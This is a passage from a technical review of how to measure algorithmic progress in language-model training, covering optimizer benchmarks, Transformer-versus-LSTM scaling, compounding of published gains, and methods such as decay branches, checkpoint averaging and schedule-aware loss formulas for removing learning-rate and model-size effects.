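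A plateau may also reflect how a model processes text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares ordinary token-based models with models that process individual bytes. The 1-billion-parameter token models appeared to plateau, though less clearly on tasks that required generating text. The byte models were much worse at low compute but kept improving with no sign of saturation. With curves like these, a byte-based recipe looks worse than a token-based one in a short run but may look much better in a long one.

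### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the speedrun, the size error is probably small. The baseline trained on about 81 tokens per parameter, so its model was too small, but according to the formula it used only 13% more compute than the minimum for its loss, which is minor next to a total gain of about 30×. The February 2025 record used about 6 tokens per parameter, and whether its model is too small or too large depends on how the recipe improved. If data and parameters had become equally more effective, the best ratio would still be roughly 25, the model would now be too large, and the record would waste about 20% of its compute. The measured gain would then be slightly too low. If all the improvement had come from better use of data, the best ratio would have fallen to about 2, and the model would still be too small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that a contestant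 later saved about 1.5 seconds by removing part of the first layer and training for more steps. This is only weak evidence that the model as a whole had become slightly too large, because he removed the part that mattered least.

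## Do gains seen in short, small runs survive in long, large ones?

A gain measured in one run applies to one training length and one model size. Experiments that vary both show that the gain can grow or shrink with scale. In the most careful comparison of optimizers, the newer ones' advantage shrank as the models grew. In experiments on model design, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than tripled as compute increased over a modest range. A small run can therefore overstate or understate the gain in a large one, even if its learning rate has fully decayed and its model is the right size for its data.

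### Training curves that cross

A recipe that leads early in training may not lead at the end. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, compared two runs of the image-recognition network ResNet-50, both using the Adam optimizer. The error curves crossed several times, and so did the curves of each run's best result so far. One run led for most of the training, but the other overtook it near the end, and they finished with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. With the threshold method, the choice of target would determine which run looked faster.

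Dahl and colleagues conclude that directly comparing two training curves has no clear meaning until someone defines when training is complete. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, defines it as reaching a target, set for each task close to the best result that standard methods reliably achieve. The score depends on how long a training algorithm takes to reach the target on fixed hardware. Entrants may change the training algorithm but not the model. A demanding target stops a brief early lead from counting, though Dahl and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary.

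*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. In the division that allowed some tuning for each task, the winner used Distributed Shampoo, an optimizer that transforms updates with whole matrices instead of rescaling each parameter separately. Averaged over eight tasks, it was about 28% faster than the baseline, which used NadamW, a close relative of AdamW. The published run times imply that "28% faster" means 28% less time, or a speedup factor of about 1.4. In the division without such tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW won and was about 8% faster than that division's baseline.

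The speed-ups behind these averages vary widely. Distributed Shampoo was 2.3 times as fast as the baseline at learning to predict molecular properties, but only 1.05 times as fast on one of the speech-recognition tasks. The averages also depend on how the organisers count failures. When an algorithm missed a target, Kasimbeg and colleagues calculated its speed-up as if it had succeeded just as time ran out. Under this generous rule, an entry with valid times on only four of the eight tasks ranked third by average speed-up. The official score gives no credit for a missed target.

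In a later round, the choice of target affected which entry won. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tested 13 entries on nine tasks, now including language modelling, and required each entry to use the same settings throughout. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, and the better of two Muon entries came sixth. When the organisers made every target 12% easier, that Muon entry rose to first place. On the language task, this change amounts to only about 0.11 nats of loss. Part of Muon's rise came from runs that had narrowly missed the original targets and scored nothing, so crossing curves don't fully explain it. Easing targets by the same percentage also helps much more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, the NadamW baseline needed about 75% of its original time on the language task, but only 5% on predicting advertisement clicks.

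A run can also be too short for a new method to take effect. The second-place entry used AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. It was set to phase in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were designed to last only 8,000 to 113,000. The entry therefore behaved like a well-tuned AdamW, and its high rank is not evidence for AdEMAMix. Another entry phased in the average within each run. It reached the language target in 27% of the time budget, compared with 38% for the baseline, but came twelfth overall because it did poorly on other tasks.

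### Optimizer gains after fair tuning

AlgoPerf varies the task but does not test how an optimizer's advantage changes as a language model grows. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by comparing eleven optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla amount of text, which they set at 20 tokens per parameter.

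They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. Full tuning would have taken too much compute for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, so they predicted its best settings from the trend in smaller models.

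The speed-ups come from a curve fitted to AdamW's final losses at each model size, which gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss. Every loss came from a finished run, so unfinished learning-rate decay did not distort the comparison.

Many earlier papers claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 2× over AdamW, but no optimizer exceeded 1.4× in these tests. A major reason is that the earlier baselines were poorly tuned. Many of the papers took AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the peak learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer would not solve the problem, because the best values differ. The best weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

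The 2026 AlgoPerf results show that tuning can change how optimizers rank. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers and scored them by how quickly they reached the targets. Muon scored 1.97 and NadamW 1.51 when each used its best setting for each task, but NadamW was slightly ahead, at 0.99 to 0.93, when each used one setting for all tasks. That small difference is uncertain because the scores for runs that missed a target depend on extrapolating the training curve.

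The fastest optimizers in Wen and colleagues' tests, including Muon, Soap and Kron, all multiply gradients by matrices, as Distributed Shampoo does. Their speedup over AdamW was largest, up to 1.4×, at 130 million parameters. It fell to roughly 1.3× at the next two sizes and about 1.1× at 1.2 billion for the optimizers tested there. At that size, their lower loss no longer brought better benchmark results. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 on the benchmarks and Muon 66.98.

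The last step of this decline is less certain than the earlier ones. By the loss formula, a 1.1× gain in the longest 1.2-billion-parameter run lowers the loss by only about 0.005 nats. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings against a full search only for AdamW at the shortest training length, where those settings came within 0.003 nats of the best. If Muon's settings were slightly further from optimal than AdamW's, that could account for much of the drop. At 520 million parameters, a 1.3× gain lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats, well above the tuning error. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) concludes the opposite, that such optimizers keep their advantage when their settings are transferred between model sizes.

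Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. This prediction extrapolates from a very small difference to about 34 times the compute of the equivalent 1.2-billion-parameter run. The developers of at least one large model, Kimi K2, nevertheless trained it with a variant of Muon. Their choice does not measure Muon's gain, but it is a reason not to treat the predicted reversal as established.

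Unlike larger models, longer training increased the speed-up from Muon, Soap and Kron. Some of this increase may come from holding model size fixed, which can make a constant gain appear to rise. Under the loss formula, a recipe that makes parameters 1.15 times as effective would appear as a 1.14× gain for a 130-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, but as 1.33× at 160. This effect cannot explain the decline with model size, because those comparisons keep tokens per parameter the same. At 160 tokens per parameter, the formula gives almost the same gain, 1.34×, for the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

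The best optimizer also changed with training length. Muon led at up to 4 times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 8 times. At 16 times, even NadamW beat Muon on the 130-million-parameter model. All these runs completed their learning-rate decay, so the reversals reflect training length. The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon originated, favours even shorter training. Kasimbeg and colleagues warn that this can give an incomplete picture of how an optimizer performs over longer runs.

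Learning-rate decay can also reverse the ranking of optimizers during a run. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate decayed. Some settings made the loss fall quickly at first but flatten sooner. Comparing two runs at the same point in their schedules can therefore still mislead, and Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

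Batch size can also affect which optimizer looks best. In a study by Semenov and colleagues from the same period, the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two studies to batch size. Semenov's most extensively tuned runs used 20,000 or 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Averaging over past gradients helps more when batches are small and updates are noisy, so an optimizer that relies on it can look better in a small experiment than in a large one.

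### A gain that grows with compute

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from 7.9× to 29× as the target loss fell. They estimate from their fits that a Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP to reach the higher loss and about 3 × 10^16 FLOP to reach the lower one.

The gain grows because the Transformer's loss falls more steeply. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted

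L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a),

where 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. The exponent a was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Suppose the LSTM needs g times the Transformer's compute C to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

g ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39.

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

Not every design change behaves this way. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "Retro" Transformer without four later improvements: a new activation function, a different way of encoding the order of tokens, changes to the normalization that keeps internal values in range, and a cosine learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's, so they treat the gain from these improvements as constant. That is reasonable over the range they tested, but the small difference in exponents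 would make the gain grow by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute and roughly double over seven such increases.

The switch from Kaplan's sizing rule to Chinchilla's is the other change that Gundlach and colleagues count as strongly dependent on scale. Their formula gives a gain of only about 1.1× at 10^18 FLOP, but 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the size of a large training run in 2023. A laboratory that tested the new rule only in small runs would have seen almost no benefit. They point out that some algorithms might even do worse in small tests and better in large ones, so researchers who screen ideas in small runs could discard them.

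Some optimizer gains seem to hold steady with scale, so it is too simple to say that architecture gains grow and optimizer gains shrink. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over plain stochastic gradient descent, an older, simpler optimizer, changed little with scale. They also cite a study of Muon that found little change in its scaling exponent. Wen and colleagues object that this study covered only the Chinchilla amount of text and relied on intermediate checkpoints. Their own study is broader but stops at 1.2 billion parameters.

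When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the model. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2×. All the models in the series use the same recipe, so the growth relative to LSTMs comes from larger compute budgets, not new inventions.

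### Extending the trend to the largest models

At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× of algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000×. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget brings their total much closer:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
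| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget used for the 2025 frontier, they make up 91%.

The obvious objection is that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond their experiments. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is roughly 65,000 times larger, so a small error in the slope can have a very large effect on the estimate. They tested this sensitivity by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25%. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they fixed the coefficient A instead. They prefer the first version because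 the second also changes the losses within the measured range.

The fits are close, with statistical errors on the exponents of at most 0.001, and the Transformer's exponent agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found. But a line that fits the data closely may not stay straight far outside it. The evidence for LSTMs is also weaker. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They did test two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size.

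Evidence from other studies is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found a steeper slope for Transformers in models of speech, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in how several translation designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, improved with more data.

That the total comes close to 22,000× is only weak support. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that estimates from published models may be an order of magnitude too high. The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla step also uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be inaccurate. With the refitted constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4× instead of 3.7×, and the total falls to about 2,200×. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows within the tested range, but the estimate of its size at frontier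 budgets could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Multiplying published gains

Analysts often estimate total progress by multiplying gains from separate papers. If one change saves a factor of 2 and another a factor of 3, the estimated total is a factor of 6. This assumes that the changes do not interfere with each other, and that each reported gain was fairly measured and still holds at the scale of interest.

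Gundlach and colleagues tested the first assumption. They removed recent improvements one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, from changing the normalization, was 1.87×. Multiplying the separate estimates for the improvements missing from the Retro Transformer gives 3.55×, but the modern Transformer's measured gain over the Retro version was 1.33×. For the full change from LSTM to modern Transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain 7.9×. The researchers suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern design than in its original one, so removing improvements one at a time exaggerates their value.

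Part of the shortfall seems to come from the method of measurement. The separate gains come from models of one size, while the 1.33× compares frontiers fitted across several sizes. Using individual training curves, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7× for all the improvements together, so multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain by a factor of only about 1.3. The choice between single curves and fitted frontiers changes the measured combined gain by a factor of 2, more than the interference between improvements does.

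To include changes they did not test, they still multiply their measured small-scale gain of 7.9× by published estimates of about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, which gives 76×. Their own results suggest that such products are too high, so this figure is more useful as a rough ceiling than as a best estimate. They also found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report a larger gain than later papers that test it, as Wen and colleagues found for optimizers.

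An informal online estimate of the compute needed to match GPT-3, about four years after its release, shows how much judgement such a calculation can involve. It combines these median gains:

| Source of the gain | Median |
|---|---|
| Newer Transformer components and training settings | 2.5× |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5× |
| Unpublished improvements at OpenAI | 3.5× |
| Chinchilla sizing | 3.0× |
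| Better data | 2.2× |

Multiplying the gains gives about 144×, and sampling from the full range for each gain gives a median of about 170×. To allow for overlap, the author estimated each gain assuming OpenAI had already made the changes listed above it.

The first gain was originally reported as 6×, based on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute. GPT-3 used roughly 1,600 times as much compute. The author cut the figure to 2.5×, with an 80% interval of 1.25× to 6×, because gains of this size often shrink in larger models. Keeping the 6× would have raised the total from 170× to about 410×.

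No experiment at GPT-3's scale determined how large the cut should be. The Retro Transformer lacks several of the same improvements, and its results of 1.33× and 2.7× suggest that 6× may be too high even before any adjustment for scale. But a discount for scale can also make an estimate for large models worse, as it would have if applied to a small-scale measurement of the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

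## How can the effect of the schedule be removed?

Anyone with enough compute can remove the effect of the learning-rate schedule by finishing a separate training run at each amount of compute they want to compare. Methods that need less compute reuse most of a single run, imitate the learning-rate decay by averaging checkpoints, or calculate the decay's effect with a formula. These methods require extra assumptions, and someone who has only a published curve must make the most assumptions.

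### A separate finished run for each budget

An analyst can train a new recipe at several lengths, with each schedule ending at the last step of its run, and draw a curve through only the final losses. The point where the curve meets an old model's final loss gives the least compute the new recipe needs to match that model.

Each learning-rate schedule has to match the length of its training run. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *MiniCPM* for a model with 36 million parameters at four run lengths, from 20 to 80 tokens per parameter.

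Researchers judge the cheaper methods against finished runs like these, which have little random error. When Luo and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter model with three different random seeds, the losses had a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats. For the 124-million-parameter model at 3.1 billion tokens, that corresponds to 0.4% of the compute. Poor settings can cause larger errors. The method assumes that the peak learning rate, warmup and batch size suit every training length, but Porian and colleagues showed that a long warmup badly distorts short runs. Both recipes should also decay to the same fraction of the peak rate, since a schedule that stops at a tenth of the peak can leave some excess loss.

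The main drawback is cost, because every additional length means training again from the beginning.

### Decay branches from one long run

Training at a constant learning rate can end at any time, because the decay can start from any saved checkpoint. The analyst trains one long run at a constant rate and saves checkpoints. From each chosen checkpoint, they start a short branch that lowers the rate to zero and record the loss at the end of the branch. The main run continues from the undecayed checkpoint. The compute for each loss measurement is the compute used by the main run up to the checkpoint plus the compute used by the branch.

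Two groups tested how long the branches need to be:

| Test | Branch length (share of all steps or tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 36 million parameters | 2.5% | Too short |
| Hu and colleagues, 36 million parameters | 10% | As good as longer branches |
| Hägele and colleagues, 124 million parameters | 10–20% | Overtakes cosine within this range; little further benefit beyond it |
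| Hägele and colleagues, 20 billion tokens | 5% | Almost matches cosine |

The last result suggests that long runs need proportionally shorter branches. That experiment used a decay that lowers the learning rate quickly at first and then more slowly, which Hägele and colleagues found better than a linear decay. They also found that the best constant rate was about half the best peak rate for a cosine schedule, so an analyst who copies the peak rate from a cosine run may set the rate too high and make the recipe perform worse.

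With 20% branches, models of 33 to 360 million parameters reached almost the same losses as separate cosine runs. Benchmark scores also matched those of cosine runs for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion and 460 billion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, the only evidence is one short run of 12 billion tokens.

The saving depends on the spacing of the budgets. If branches take up a share r of each run, and the run lengths are D1 to Dn, the total is

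tokens = (1 − r) × longest length + r × (D1 + D2 + … + Dn).

Suppose an analyst wants the loss of the 124-million-parameter model after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion tokens:

| Method | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate runs | 15 billion | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| One run with 20% branches | 7 billion | 5.2 × 10^18 |
| One run with 10% branches | 6 billion | 4.5 × 10^18 |

With 20% branches, the main run takes 4 billion tokens and the five branches take 3 billion, for a total of 7 billion. A single finished run of 5 billion tokens would give only one point, so the other four points add only 2 billion tokens. The saving is proportionally smaller if the lengths double each time. From 1 to 16 billion tokens, separate runs take 31 billion in total and 20% branches take 19 billion, because the longest run makes up more than half of each total.

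Hägele and colleagues estimate that 10% branches would have cut the compute for the Chinchilla models from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming four training lengths per model. They report saving about half the compute in their own experiments, although the formula gives a saving of only 40% for 20% branches at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. Hu and colleagues used six branches for each of six model sizes, starting from checkpoints at 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. According to the formula, with 10% branches this would take 36% of the compute needed for separate runs.

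In the earlier example, the new recipe had a true gain of 2×, but the unfinished curve gave only 1.6×. Branches correct this error. By the loss formula, branches of the new recipe that end at 1, 1.5 and 2 billion tokens reach losses of 3.38, 3.27 and 3.20. A curve through these points reaches the old model's loss of 3.26 at about 1.55 billion tokens, half the 3.1 billion that the old model used, so the measured gain is 2×. With 20% branches, training the new recipe takes 2.5 billion tokens in total.

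In practice, branches and cosine runs differ slightly, by up to 0.006 nats in Wen and colleagues' experiments. That is equivalent to about 9% of compute for the 124-million-parameter model after 100 billion tokens. If both recipes use equally long branches, part of that error should cancel.

The decay should also use the same data as the rest of the run. Many developers save their best data for this stage, so some of the improvement during the decay can come from the data rather than the learning rate. Hu and colleagues ran the decay of their 2.4-billion-parameter model twice, once with ordinary data and once with high-quality data and instruction examples mixed in. After both versions were fine-tuned on the same 4 billion tokens, the first scored 27.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the second scored 42.3.

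### Averaging checkpoints and training without a schedule

An analyst can avoid the branches by averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints. In Wen and colleagues' picture, if the checkpoints lie on different sides of the valley, their average lies closer to the river at the bottom.

A little arithmetic shows why this resembles decay. Suppose a model starts with parameters θ and changes by u1, u2, u3 and u4 during four equal stretches of training. The average of the checkpoints at the ends of the four stretches is

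θ + u1 + 0.75 u2 + 0.5 u3 + 0.25 u4.

Later changes count for less in the average, roughly as if the learning rate had fallen in steps to a quarter of its value. Unequal weights can imitate other decay shapes, and *WSM* (2025) shows how to convert various decay schedules into averaging weights. The match is approximate because actually lowering the learning rate during training would have led to different parameter values and updates.

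Hägele and colleagues averaged checkpoints of a 210-million-parameter model. With a constant learning rate, averaging lowered the loss considerably, but not as much as actually decaying the learning rate. Averaging windows of up to 2,500 steps worked best. Averaging also improved intermediate checkpoints of a cosine run, bringing their losses largely in line with the best losses of shorter cosine runs. Because averaging needs no further training, it is useful for existing runs.

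Large developers already merge checkpoints. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the technical reports on DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 mention the technique but give no detailed procedures. It compares the benchmark scores of mixture-of-experts models of several sizes before and after merging checkpoints from the constant-rate phase.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a large language model, uses averages to track quality during that phase without decay branches. At each checkpoint, the developers tried three averaging windows and kept the best result. The averages scored higher than the raw checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, but the gap narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, as expected if averaging and decay remove the same excess loss. Keeping the best of three scores also biases the result slightly upward, so an analyst comparing two recipes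 this way should choose from the same windows for both.

Averaging probably leaves some excess loss. If the new model's loss comes from an average and the old model's from a full decay, the estimated gain will probably still be too low, but by less than without averaging.

Schedule-free training builds averaging into the optimizer, so the learning rate doesn't need to decay. Schedule-Free AdamW, which won two AlgoPerf rounds, works this way. In principle, every point on its loss curve is a finished result. Hägele and colleagues found it very sensitive to its momentum settings, which control how strongly past gradients affect each update. With one pair of settings, the loss rose towards the end of a long run. Another pair did remarkably well, but a constant learning rate with a final decay matched or beat both. The best settings may also depend on the length of training, so the curve may still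 depend partly on the planned length.

Switching to a schedule-free optimizer also changes the recipe. It can give a fair comparison if both recipes use it, but it cannot correct a run already trained with another optimizer.

### Cyclic schedules

Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, proposed letting the learning rate rise and fall repeatedly between two bounds. *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates* (2022) uses this idea to trace the whole trade-off curve between accuracy and training time in one run. Each time the learning rate reaches its minimum, the model's accuracy gives one point on the curve.

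In many cases, the cyclic curve was 0.5 percentage points below the curve from separate runs. This gap can correspond to a lot of compute late in training, when accuracy improves slowly, as AlexNet's did. Some of the error should cancel when both recipes follow the same cycles, but only if they recover equally well each time the learning rate rises.

The method worked mainly on image-recognition networks such as ResNet-50, and the paper leaves open whether it works for transformers. Evidence from language models is discouraging. When Hägele and colleagues raised the learning rate again after a cosine schedule, the loss jumped and recovered only slowly. Wen and colleagues also got a worse final result from a run with two full cosine cycles than from one with two short decays.

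For language models, the small saving in tokens from using a cyclic run instead of branches hardly seems worth this risk. In the example with five budgets, a cyclic run would take 5 billion tokens, while branches take 6 or 7 billion and leave the main run undisturbed.

### Formulas that predict the loss under any schedule

A formula that includes the learning rate can estimate what a finished run would have achieved without anyone training it. Tissue and Wang describe the loss at step s as

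L(s) = L0 + A × S1^(−α) − C × S2.

L0 is the loss that would remain after unlimited training at a constant rate. S1 is the sum of all the learning rates so far, so A × S1^(−α) shrinks as training proceeds. S2 measures the effect of lowering the rate. Every cut in the rate adds

size of the cut × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^n)

to S2, where n is the number of steps since the cut and λ is slightly below 1. With λ at 0.999, a cut takes effect over roughly the next 1,000 steps and eventually adds 1,000 times its own size. Tissue and Wang included this delay because the loss in their experiments kept falling for a while after the learning rate had turned upwards.

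They fitted the formula to two runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, each 20,000 steps long. The result was

L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429 × S1^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S2.

The peak learning rate was 0.0002, so lowering it to zero eventually adds 0.2 to S2 and reduces the loss by about 0.08 nats. The formula then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with other schedules, including one that raised and lowered the rate several times. The average error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats.

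With these constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.737 after 60,000 steps at the constant rate, and the same loss after 30,000 steps if the rate is lowered to zero over the last 3,000. If the longer run used a new recipe and the target were an old model's final loss of 2.737, the threshold method would understate the gain by a factor of two because the longer run's schedule was unfinished. An error of 0.005 nats in the formula would change the corrected gain by only about 6%.

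In a more demanding test, Tissue and Wang's formula also correctly predicted that a cosine-shaped decay would work better than Hägele and colleagues' fast-then-slow decay if the decay took up half of the run. Hägele and colleagues had found the opposite when the decay took up 10% or 20% of the run, and had cautioned that the order might change at very different decay lengths. Tissue and Wang confirmed the prediction in 50,000-step experiments.

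One weakness is that the predictions depend on λ. A value of 0.99 instead of 0.999 makes learning-rate cuts take effect sooner and favours shorter decays, so Tissue and Wang recommend testing λ in each new setup. Another is that past cuts can keep lowering the predicted loss even when the learning rate is almost zero and the parameters barely move.

Luo and colleagues' multi-power law keeps the first two terms of Tissue and Wang's formula but describes the effect of a learning-rate cut differently. They found that the benefit grows quickly at first and then keeps growing slowly, following a power law, whereas the momentum in Tissue and Wang's formula makes it level off exponentially. The refined law needs seven constants in total.

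Luo and colleagues fitted both formulas to three runs at each model size. Two lasted 24,000 steps, with a constant and a cosine schedule, and the third lasted 16,000 steps with one sudden cut in the rate. They then predicted unseen schedules, some of them 72,000 steps long:

| Parameters | Average error, Tissue and Wang's formula (nats) | Average error, multi-power law (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
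| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The multi-power law was more accurate at every size, although its developers ran the comparison. In another test, they used two 24,000-step runs to predict the final loss of a 128,000-step cosine run. The error was less than a third of the error from a standard scaling law fitted to the final losses of six cosine runs, and the two runs took about a fifth as much compute as the six.

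The multi-power law becomes less accurate at higher peak learning rates and over very long runs. Its constants also change with batch size, and probably with most other parts of the recipe. An analyst comparing two recipes should therefore fit the law to each one separately. If they reuse the old recipe's constants for a new optimizer, they assume that learning-rate decay helps both optimizers equally.

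Other formulas need even less data. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* fits its law to the loss curve of a single run whose learning rate falls in two steps. The fitted law predicts loss curves under cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules for models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) starts from reference runs at a constant learning rate and uses a single shared constant to predict losses across schedules and model sizes. It tested these predictions on image data.

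All these formulas use the stated learning rate. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the loss depends on an effective rate, which combines the stated rate with the magnitude of the model's parameters. Runs with different stated schedules but the same effective schedule followed nearly the same loss curve, including in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model. Two recipes with the same stated schedule could therefore behave differently if one keeps its parameter values smaller, for instance through stronger weight decay. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the multi-power law to use an effective rate, but outsiders can rarely calculate this rate from a published paper.

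### What an outsider can do with a published curve

An outsider who has only a loss curve and a description of the schedule is safest using the last point on the curve, provided that the learning rate had finished decaying. If the developer has also released intermediate checkpoints, the outsider can average them or run a decay branch from one, using perhaps a tenth of the original compute.

Researchers without checkpoints can fit a schedule formula to the loss curve. Luo and colleagues did this for OLMo 7B, an open language model trained with a linear decay, and Tissue and Wang did it for the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM and a smaller OLMo model. Both groups report close fits, but a close fit to one curve is weaker evidence for a formula than a correct prediction for another schedule. In a run with a linear decay, the sum of the learning rates and the total fall in the rate increase together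 from start to finish, so it is hard to tell from the curve which of them lowered the loss. A long constant phase followed by a decay separates the two effects much better.

Hu and colleagues applied a simpler correction to the published curves of Meta's Llama 2 models. The cosine schedule had raised the losses in the middle of each run, so they replaced that part of the curve with a straight line to approximate the losses that finished runs would have reached. They then estimated where each model's curve would meet that of the next larger one. Their figures imply a compute-optimal ratio of about 72 to 99 tokens per parameter, but they call the estimate rough. The published curves cannot confirm that the losses of finished runs would lie on a straight line.

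Another option is to subtract a standard amount from the loss to account for decay. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that generate text by removing noise from it, found that decay improved the loss by a nearly constant 2.45%. At a loss of 3.26, that is 0.08 nats, close to the figures from Tissue and Wang's formula and Porian and colleagues' experiments. But the agreement may be a coincidence, since Tissue and Wang found that the benefit grows with model size and the number of decay steps. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), a study of models trained on text and images, found that the benefit depends on the mix of data and grows with model size for text, but not for image captions.

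The stated schedule may also omit changes that affect the loss in a similar way. When Hu and colleagues doubled the batch size of their 1.2-billion-parameter model partway through training, the loss dropped suddenly while the learning rate was still constant. Larger batches make each update less noisy, so they probably remove some of the excess loss that a lower learning rate would remove. An outsider who does not know about such a change will misjudge how much excess loss remains.

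Given these uncertainties, a range is more defensible than a single corrected number. In the example with a true gain of 2×, the new model's unfinished curve reaches the old final loss of 3.26 late, which gives an estimate of 1.6×. If the outsider assumes that completing the decay would remove 0.08 nats, they look for the point where the curve reaches 3.34 instead and estimate 2.2×. The true gain lies between the two estimates because the unfinished schedule added 0.05 nats, less than the assumed 0.08. On longer runs, the range quickly becomes too wide to be useful. For the same model near 100 billion tokens, an allowance of 0.08 nats changes the estimated gain by a factor of about 2.5.

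## How can the effect of model size be removed, and when can one curve be trusted?

To remove the effect of model size, an analyst finds the best model size for each recipe at every compute budget, then compares the recipes' best results across those budgets instead of comparing two runs. This takes dozens of finished runs. Training one well-chosen size per budget takes far less compute and is usually almost as accurate. A single curve can be enough to predict a run's final result, but comparing two recipes is harder.

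### Measuring the distance between two frontiers

The analyst picks several compute budgets and trains the old recipe at about five model sizes for each. Every run at a given budget uses the same compute and finishes its learning-rate decay. (Decay branches can supply some of these losses more cheaply.) Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the final losses at one budget form a shallow U. A parabola fitted to the U gives the best size and the lowest loss. The analyst then fits a curve through the lowest losses from all the budgets,

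L = E + K/C^γ,

and repeats the procedure for the new recipe. The gain at a chosen loss is the horizontal distance between the two frontiers, expressed as a ratio of compute.

Suppose the new recipe makes each parameter 1.5 times as effective, so that its true gain is 1.5× at every scale. The loss formula gives these frontiers:

| Compute (FLOP) | Lowest loss, old recipe | Lowest loss, new recipe | Difference (nats) | Gain at the new recipe's loss |
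|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.49 | 3.37 | 0.117 | 1.5× |
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 0.096 | 1.5× |
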